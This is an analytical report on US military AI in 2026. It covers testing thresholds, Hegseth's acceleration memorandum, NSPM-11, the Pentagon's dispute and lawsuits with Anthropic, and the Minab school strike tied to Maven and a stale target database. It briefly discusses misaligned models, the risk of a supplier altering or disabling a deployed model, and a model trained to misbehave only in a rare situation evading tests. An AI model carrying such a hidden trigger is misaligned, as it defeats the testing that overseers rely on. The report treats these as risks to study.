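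Courtney would match the amount of testing to the danger. An office chatbot would go through a 72-hour automated check. An aid for logistics or intelligence analysis that one service had certified would get a 15-day review by the others. Targeting software would need the full process in DOT&E's manual. This is sensible, but the boundary between the last two groups could cause trouble. Maven's labels help analysts look through images, but they also start the process that leads to a strike. A programme manager in a hurry would have good reason to call such a system an intelligence aid to avoid the full process.

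Browne and Bailey want to supplement the Pentagon's technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operations. A model can reach level 7 through a demonstration of a prototype, with little attention to its data or its users. They would make every AI system pass five separate checks:

- alignment, meaning that it stays within the commander's intentions and the law;
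- justified confidence, based on test results;
- governance, including who may update the model and who can switch it off;
- data readiness;
- human readiness, including whether operators know its limits.

A strong result on one check could not make up for failure on another. A detector with 299 clean trials would still not be ready if its operators had never learned where it fails. Browne and Bailey admit that it is hard to say how much alignment is enough, and that safety-critical functions may need thousands of test cases. An official could use their checks to decide which questions to ask, but would still have to choose an acceptable error rate.

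Continuous testing also requires someone to find out the right answers. Drone crews can often see a miss on video, but an analyst may need hours to establish whether a recommended target was genuine. If an update raised a model's error rate from 1 to 3 per cent, analysts checking 300 recommendations should expect about nine errors instead of three. An alarm set to go off at seven or more errors would catch the change about four times in five, and would go off about 3 per cent of the time if the rate had not changed. Even at ten minutes each, checking all 300 recommendations would take an analyst 50 hours.

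## The US acceleration strategy of 2026 and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, seven months after cutting the Pentagon's testing office, Hegseth ordered the department to adopt AI faster. In his six-page strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he calls military AI a race and tells staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, would not accept those risks for two possible uses of its model, and by March it was suing the department.

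### Risk tolerance without numbers

Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a model's behaviour follows the intentions of the people who build and use it. A misaligned model may understand an instruction and still do something else. But the memorandum also uses "aligned" to mean agreeing with policy, and the sentence comes in a paragraph about adoption rates, so Hegseth may partly have meant that offices should not wait until everyone agrees. The technical meaning is more natural in a strategy for AI, but on either reading he was asking staff to accept more mistakes to save time.

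In the notation of the acceptance threshold, the expected harm from errors is (1 − p)C, so Hegseth was claiming that W > (1 − p)C. This is true whenever the error rate, 1 − p, is below W/C. The table below uses invented values of C and sets W at 1. Its last column applies the earlier formula for clean trials to each limit on the error rate.

| Use of a model | C | Error rate above which haste is worse than delay | Clean trials needed |
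|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine documents | 2 | 50% | 5 |
| Summarising intelligence for an analyst | 20 | 5% | 59 |
| Attacking targets without human approval | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Hegseth made his claim about military AI in general, but it is probably right about the first use and could be badly wrong about the third. The same memorandum covers GenAI.mil, a platform that gives three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models, and Agent Network, a project to build AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Commanders may still be stricter than Hegseth, and a strategy cannot set an error rate for every use, but this one could have specified which uses need more evidence than others.

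### Thirty days for a new model

Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for troops to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The 30 days cover testing, network approval and delivery.

Each new model has to be tested from the start. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, describes the process for Claude. Engineers cannot patch a Claude model as they would ordinary software, so they train a new one to replace it. The department and its cloud providers then test the new model's security and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models before approving it for operations.

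A good argument for hurrying is that the old model makes mistakes too. Suppose it errs in 4 per cent of tasks and a typical new model errs in 2 per cent, but one new model in ten has a hidden fault that raises its error rate to 20 per cent. An untested new model then errs in 3.8 per cent of tasks on average, slightly less than the old one. If the fault raises the error rate to 50 per cent instead, the average is 6.8 per cent, and units should keep the old model until testers have checked the new one.

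A month is plenty of time to find either fault, but not one that appears once in 10,000 uses, which 600 trials would miss about 94 per cent of the time. Such a fault hardly matters in drafting documents, but it could matter a great deal in weapons. The rule would be easier to defend if it applied only to uses where a rare error does little harm.

### Waivers and "blockers"

Hegseth told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, meaning rules the department made for itself. The board cannot waive the testing director's opinion before full production, because the law requires it. It can apparently waive the requirement for a test set that developers never see, which comes from a department manual. Hegseth did not exempt any of the department's own rules from waiver or require the board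 to publish its waivers.

Some of those rules should be dropped. Hegseth wanted one part of the department to accept another's network authorisations quickly, which would address the delays of three to six months that Courtney described.

The memorandum also mentions testing in an ambiguous paragraph about "blockers". Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate blockers to data sharing, network authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He may have meant the obstacles that slow these activities down, since he presumably did not want to abolish hiring. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes testing sound like one of the inhibiting policies, and an official who wants to skip a test can cite that reading.

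Hegseth's measures of success mostly reward speed and use. The Chief Digital and AI Office has to track how fast projects deploy, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Usage and mission impact largely determine future funding, although usage is a poor guide to whether officers trust a system and an even poorer guide to whether it works. An assessment of mission impact could account for errors, but Hegseth did not ask for an error rate.

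He also wanted units to try systems in the field and report back within days, as Ukrainian drone crews do. That works less well for intelligence summaries, whose errors may never be discovered.

### Any lawful use

AI companies' contracts normally include a usage policy that forbids certain uses of their models. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models free from any such terms that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a contract, only the law and the department's own policies limit what a unit may do with a model.

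The law covers some questions of reliability. Commanders must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and they may not use a weapon too erratic to aim at a military target. But many unreliable uses are lawful. A commander who follows bad advice from a planning tool and loses his own soldiers has probably broken no law. The department would have to rely on its testers and policies to prevent such losses, but Hegseth had cut the testing staff and given Michael's board power to waive many of the policies.

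Hegseth also launched seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network and GenAI.mil, and wanted users to demonstrate first versions within six months, by 9 July. Two outside analysts say the department missed that deadline. Their claim is hard to check because the projects report monthly to the deputy secretary and Hegseth did not ask for public reports. A missed deadline could mean that the projects were in trouble or that someone took the time to fix a fault.

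### What NSPM-11 adds

President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, replacing a Biden administration memorandum and extending the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the new memorandum a decisive shift from putting governance first to prioritizing adoption.

Trump told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". But NSPM-11 covers assurance in more detail than Hegseth's memorandum does. It requires agencies to test AI systems and ensure that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of reliability is close to the usual engineering one. Robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions, so testers would have to look for the effects of distribution shift.

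NSPM-11 does not specify how reliable a system must be or require better tests before faster adoption. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their procurement rules so that they could adopt new models rapidly. Defence and intelligence officials had the same deadline to submit standard testing methods, which then needed a review before publication. If everyone met the deadline exactly, faster procurement would begin before the testing methods were published.

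Critics object that the memorandum creates no office for assurance and provides no money for it. It does not mention the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The National Security Agency, which mainly handles signals intelligence and the security of government networks, leads the Pentagon's part of the work on testing methods. A new test range for AI and research into reliability both depend on money from Congress. The complaint about money is a little unfair to Trump, because no president can appropriate money by memorandum, but he could have named an official to be responsible for the results. The privacy group EPIC makes a different criticism in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of claiming to support civil liberties without acting to protect them.

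The section on assurance also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement does not ensure that the system is accurate. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

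### Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It is not publicly clear whether he did.

The directive dates from 2012, and the department revised it in 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban these weapons, but designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and testers must try the weapons in realistic conditions. Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before fielding.

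Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thought an update might radically alter the American approach to AI in war. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a smaller change, but notes that people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The definition determines which systems get the senior review. A drone that flies the last 300 metres to a target its pilot chose is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not select the target. A program that proposes thousands of targets a day is not one either if a person approves each target, even when that person has no time to check.

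Congress could write limits into law, and Michael's board could not waive them. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute with Anthropic began before Hegseth's memorandum. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of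 Americans.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in e-mails to Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. In terms of the threshold formula, he thought p was too low for such a high C. He wrote on 15 January that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

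Besides its concerns about reliability, Anthropic said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". It objected to mass surveillance partly because Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and partly because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. A perfectly reliable model would make the second problem worse.

The basis for an objection affects how long the limits should last. An objection based on reliability should lapse once a model passes a hard enough test, but one based on values may never lapse. Amodei's case would have been stronger with an error rate or a proposed test. In the court's summary, he relied on Anthropic's training and testing of Claude but gave no figure.

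### The Pentagon's argument

The department argued mainly about authority. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. In public he accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

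The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates an operational risk, even if it does not intend sabotage.

Michael gave two examples. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, the arrangement would have been useless in an emergency. The Air Force's permission rule for Patriot in 2003 had the same weakness, although Patriot crews were asking their own side for permission, not a company. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a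 military operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Amodei had told the department before it acted that Anthropic did not object to that use.

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei agreed with the department that it, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he added that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and refused the new terms. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

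### From a contract dispute to a ban

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
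| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | The California court blocks the measures before it |
| 8 April | The Washington court declines to suspend a separate designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the department by two votes to one |
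| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Hegseth's first threat treats Claude as a danger, and his second treats it as a necessity. These positions seem inconsistent but are partly compatible, because an army that depends on a supplier has more to fear from losing it. But if Hegseth feared sabotage, forcing the company to keep supplying models would have made little sense.

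The formal justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, that the model might degrade, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was becoming more hostile in the press. Yet on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

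The company's e-mails to the department were more restrained than an internal message in which Amodei accused the department and OpenAI, a rival that had just announced its own Pentagon deal, of lying about their safety arrangements. A news site published the message only after the designation, so it cannot have been a reason for the designation.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws. The older one lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not meet this condition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

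Much of her reasoning concerned what Anthropic was able to do. Undisputed evidence showed that it could not see the department's prompts to Claude, or change or shut down a model after delivery. It also could not enforce its two limits by technical means. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case had to rest on a lack of trust in the company.

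The Washington case concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report that quotes the opinion at length, explains that the majority took the law to cover the risk of any person manipulating a product to deny its function. The definition did not require bad motives, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges responded to the argument about finished models by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version in training and that the department cannot use old versions indefinitely.

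That is a real risk, and testing would not remove it entirely, because a model trained to refuse only in one very rare situation would probably pass. But every supplier's models carry the same risk, so it is a better reason for the department to worry about suppliers in general than to consider Anthropic worse than the others.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deceptive or subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, whereas Lin had concluded that the refusal alone would not have led to such measures.

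The Washington court had also compared risks in April, while the United States was fighting Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's access to AI during a war. The court treated interference with the department as a much greater harm than a mistaken designation. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood.

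### The position in late 2026

The Washington designation remains in force, but the California ruling set aside the other one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

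The department has been replacing Claude. In March its chief information officer ordered units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. On 11 September officials expected to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). By then the military had used Claude in combat. Analysts who had learned where Claude tends to fail now have to learn where its replacements do, and until then their trust is likely to be poorly calibrated.

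### Is the model reliable enough, and who decides?

The dispute mixes the question of whether Claude is reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself with the question of who should set the acceptable error rate. Tests can answer the first question, at least for a stated error rate and stated conditions, but not the second.

| | Anthropic | The department |
|---|---|---|
| Can current models conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably? | Not yet | Hegseth called the concern understandable |
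| Who decides on military operations? | The department | The department |
| May a supplier refuse to permit particular lawful uses? | Yes, and the department may then buy elsewhere | No |

The two sides were closest on reliability. The department did not need to show that Claude was ready for autonomous weapons, because it was asking for permission, not announcing a plan. It could have obtained the "all lawful uses" clause and still forbidden such weapons under its own policy. Anthropic, for its part, could be correct about Claude's failures without having the right to decide what the department does about them.

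Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough, but unreliability became an argument for both sides. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges took this as a reason to let the department exclude Claude, while Amodei had used much the same fact as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. If models are as unpredictable as the judges and Michael suggest, the department should be wary of using any supplier's model in autonomous weapons.

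The legal dispute is about how severely the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. The rulings settle less about authority than the heated language suggests. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its supplier, and neither court ordered it to accept Anthropic's limits. The department could have avoided an unwanted contract term by not buying Claude. Barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic, even on civilian work, added little protection.

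Anthropic and the department each have only part of the evidence about Claude's reliability. Anthropic trained the model and knows which tests it failed, but only the department can see how it performs on classified work. A contract could have combined the two kinds of evidence by lifting the limit on autonomous weapons once a new model passed an agreed test. For the error rate of 0.1 per cent in the earlier example, the test would require about 3,000 trials without a failure in each set of conditions where the weapon might operate. The two sides would still have had to agree on who ran the test, and an independent testing office is the obvious candidate.

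The department also depends on developers to disclose their models' weaknesses. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about risks. Henderson thought that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The majority answered that Anthropic lost its place for refusing a contract term, not for speaking up. On that view, a company can sign the "any lawful use" clause and still report its model's known failures in the model card that the department requests in its testing manual.

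## AI targeting in the Iran war and the strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. US Central Command was still using Claude that morning, as part of Maven. In the first hours of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings by the US military pointed to its own forces. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so most of the evidence about the software's part in the strike comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

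### A thousand targets in a day

Reports differ about what Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts could be roughly right if Claude sorted material about sites that people or databases had already nominated. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior US officials said Maven identified the highest-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them.

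The 1,000 figure counts suggested targets, not strikes, and the Pentagon has not said how many of the suggestions its staff rejected. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days, according to The Decoder.

The time available to check each target depends on the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon has not disclosed either. The table below assumes that each reviewer works 12 hours a day and one person reviews each target. The middle column assumes a longer campaign of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 342 a day.

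| Reviewers | 1,000 targets in one day | 342 targets a day | 1,000 targets over three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes | 5 hours |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours | 25 hours |

A commander who personally approved every target on the first day would have had 43 seconds for each. A cell of 20 people, like the one at Scarlet Dragon, would have had 14 minutes for each if they divided the targets among themselves, or seven if two people had to look at each target.

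The last column is probably the most relevant to Minab. In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Kaine (2026) described "preselected lists of targets", and 25 Democratic senators noted in another letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Staff could have reviewed a fixed building at any time in those weeks. Maven's speed matters more for targets that appear after the fighting starts.

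### The outdated database entry

The school shared a block with naval buildings of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been part of their compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2016, a fence divided the site and the school had its own entrance. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds that the watchtowers were gone, the walls were blue and pink, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

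The official US target database still listed the building as military. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes a database called MIDB that dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs MIDB, had historically given Iran's navy lower priority than its missiles, according to The New York Times.

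In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database entry. Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

The New York Times also reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. It would therefore date from about 2019, three years after the fence appeared. A careful analyst could have seen a school in pictures that old, and one apparently did. Newer pictures alone would not have been enough, because someone would also have had to compare them with the label.

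Labels become less reliable with age, even if they were right at the start. If a share r of sites change use each year, the probability that a label is still right after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. If one site in a thousand changes each year, a ten-year-old label has a 99 per cent chance of being right, which would pass most of the thresholds in the earlier examples. But among 1,000 targets with labels that old, about ten labels would be wrong. Faster software does not reduce the number of wrong labels, and it allows a force to strike all the targets before anyone finds the errors.

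### The strike and its victims

The missiles hit between about 10:00 and 10:45, when 170 to 264 pupils were at the school. Just Security describes three strikes on the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. A UN fact-finding mission counted only two missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone on the American side could have seen the first impact in time to stop the next missile.

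Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. But a video located by the research group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door on the same day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

Counts of the dead vary. The lowest is the Minab prosecutor's final count of 156. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy beside it. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters and CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* report higher figures from Iranian authorities.

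| Who gives the figure | People killed |
|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, in Crust News | 156, including 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, in EconoTimes | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars | At least 157 |
| Just Security | At least 165 |
| Iranian officials, in Stewart and Zengerle | More than 175 |
| Iranian state media, in CNN | At least 182 (168 children and 14 teachers) |

Some of the confusion may come from the number 168, which state media gave as the number of children killed, while a UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died in total. The figures of 156 and 157 are probably more accurate, because they are more recent and the prosecutor's is itemised. The prosecutor works for a government at war with the United States, but had little reason to report fewer deaths than state media did. Many reports call the school a girls' school, although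 the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

### The alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed

In July CNN reported, citing three anonymous sources, that senior commanders had approved the strikes despite warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to Common Dreams, commanders were warned that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab describes the warnings as alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. It is unclear whether this platform was Maven.

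If CNN's sources are right, commanders accepted a computer-assisted target list but rejected an automatic alert about it, which was also advice from a machine. The rejection looks more like a high tolerance for risk than algorithm aversion, because the sources said that the commanders were in a hurry, not that they doubted the alerts.

Commanders had less reason to hurry with a building than with a missile launcher, which can drive away. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said the school was on an active cruise-missile base. If so, commanders had a reason to strike the base early, but they could still have left one doubtful building until someone had checked it. W for that building was close to zero in the threshold formula, so they should have required a very high p.

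The alerts may also have been too common to be much use. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. If most targets on the list carried a warning, the school's would not have stood out. In the earlier example, a commander who dismissed an alert would be right 99 times in 100, and could easily conclude that the alerts didn't matter.

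Checking the targets would have been feasible. If each of 1,000 targets needed two hours, 20 people could have finished in a little over eight days. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting them.

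### The missing civilian-harm specialists

Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Hegseth scaled it back dramatically soon after taking office in 2025 (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had systematically failed to implement its policy on civilian harm, according to an opinion article in ScheerPost (2026).

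Bloomberg later reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike. It linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role, according to EconoTimes. Such specialists might well have noticed the school, which had been visible online for years. But a small team could not have studied every target on a list of 1,000, so whether it noticed the school would have depended largely on how it chose which targets to examine. It would have been sensible to start with buildings whose labels were old.

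### Stale intelligence or over-reliance on AI

The explanations changed as more officials talked to the press.

| When it appeared | Explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Central Command made target coordinates from outdated DIA information | Sources briefed on preliminary findings |
| By July | An analyst's correction was in a tool with no link to the target database | Press accounts of the investigation |
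| July | Commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old | Three anonymous sources |
| September | Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven | People involved in the internal review, speaking to Bloomberg |

In March investigators were already examining whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the error, although officials thought this unlikely, according to Just Security. In September Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Maven had also cut the work of preparing a target list from hours to minutes. The investigators' findings are unpublished, but in October Bloomberg reported that they blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and over-reliance on AI, according to Crust News.

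The early and later accounts are compatible, because software can process a false record as its designers intended while the people using it trust the result too much. But the accounts are less independent than they look. The senators' letters repeat press reports, and the Los Angeles Times story seems to have come from Bloomberg, since it includes a reply the DIA gave to Bloomberg.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. Pentagon officials also say that commanders make the decisions to strike, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. If so, software did not order the strike, but that doesn't show how well anyone checked the target. Captain Rogers was also acting on a wrong label when he turned the firing key himself aboard the Vincennes.

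### Software, data, operators and commanders

The data were wrong in every account of the strike. If the entry had been correct, Central Command would presumably not have produced coordinates for the school. Armed forces can make this mistake without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map.

The evidence against the software is more limited. Nobody has reported that Maven misread a photograph of the school. Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso* cites Maven's 60 per cent accuracy, but that figure describes recognising objects in images, and even perfect recognition would not have corrected the database entry. Maven's apparent fault was not comparing the entry with newer information. Its developers added such checks after the strike and could presumably have added them before.

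The software may also have made the false record more convincing. Just Security warns that a system like Maven could give old data "a false aura of analytical confidence". A building's listing as a priority target may only mean that it would be worth striking if its old label were still right, but the listing looks like a new finding.

Some operators may have shown automation bias. They fit the definition better than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they could have checked a recent image or searched for the school online. But whether they showed automation bias depends on how much time they had and what their commanders had told them to do. If commanders had decided not to recheck old targets, an operator who passed the school on as a target was following a policy, much as the Israeli officers who approved Lavender's lists reportedly were.

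If CNN's sources are right, the senior commanders bear the most responsibility, because they knew the intelligence was old and had the authority to wait. The alerts reportedly concerned the age of the data and did not identify a school, so the commanders took a risk with the whole target list but did not knowingly choose to hit children. Hegseth is responsible for the cuts to civilian-protection staff, and several administrations share the blame for not replacing the target database since the 1980s.

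Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, also emphasised the command's duty, telling the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify the accuracy of intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. Maven partly made up for this shortage by speeding up the work, but people with little targeting experience are less likely to notice a bad recommendation.

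### What evidence would settle it

The Pentagon could settle much of the dispute with records it probably already has.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Would planners have chosen the school without Maven? | Strike lists from before Maven processed the data |
| Did staff trust Maven too much? | The share of its recommendations they rejected, and how long they spent on each |
| Did the alerts give a useful warning? | How many targets carried one, who dismissed it and why |
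| How reliable was the target list? | A check of a random sample of the other targets |

If the school was already on a strike list, Maven's main contribution was probably speed. Kaine's question about why the school remained on the target list for years suggests that it was, but he was relying partly on public reporting. If Maven instead moved the building from a large database onto the first day's strike list, the software played a larger role.

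The random sample would help most with estimating risk. One known error among more than 3,000 targets is a rate of about 0.03 per cent, but this is a minimum, because a mistaken strike on an empty former barracks or a warehouse that had changed hands would attract much less attention than one on a school. If investigators checked 300 of the other targets and found three more wrong labels, the estimated rate would be about 1 per cent, or roughly 30 errors in 3,000 targets.

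### The official position

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school. In May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "complex" and nearing its end. He acknowledged only that the attack on the school "correlated" with American strikes. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly, even when it needed longer to work out how to prevent them.

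By then Central Command had had the investigators' report for about a month. An official told CNN that the report needed more study because the failures went back years. Other sources described the Pentagon as in "damage control" and said nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. The official said the independent investigation had replaced that stage, but one source said the two could have run at the same time.

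Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, according to Cohen. Other units therefore could not use them to avoid repeating the mistake while US forces were still striking Iran.

Trump has changed his position several times. In March he blamed Iran, and in June he said that "mistakes are made" and "war is nasty". In July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school might be AI-generated.

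In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the findings until after the elections on 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date or formally accepted responsibility, according to EconoTimes.

### Changes to Maven after the strike

If trust means the decision to use a system, the military's trust in Maven seems to have grown after Minab. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg went ahead with making Maven an official Pentagon programme and told every branch to adopt it by September 2026, according to Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*. Unnamed officials justified this by saying that targeting in Iran, even counting Minab, was better than it would have been without Maven. They may be right, but to prove it they would need to compare error rates with and without Maven, and the article gives neither rate.

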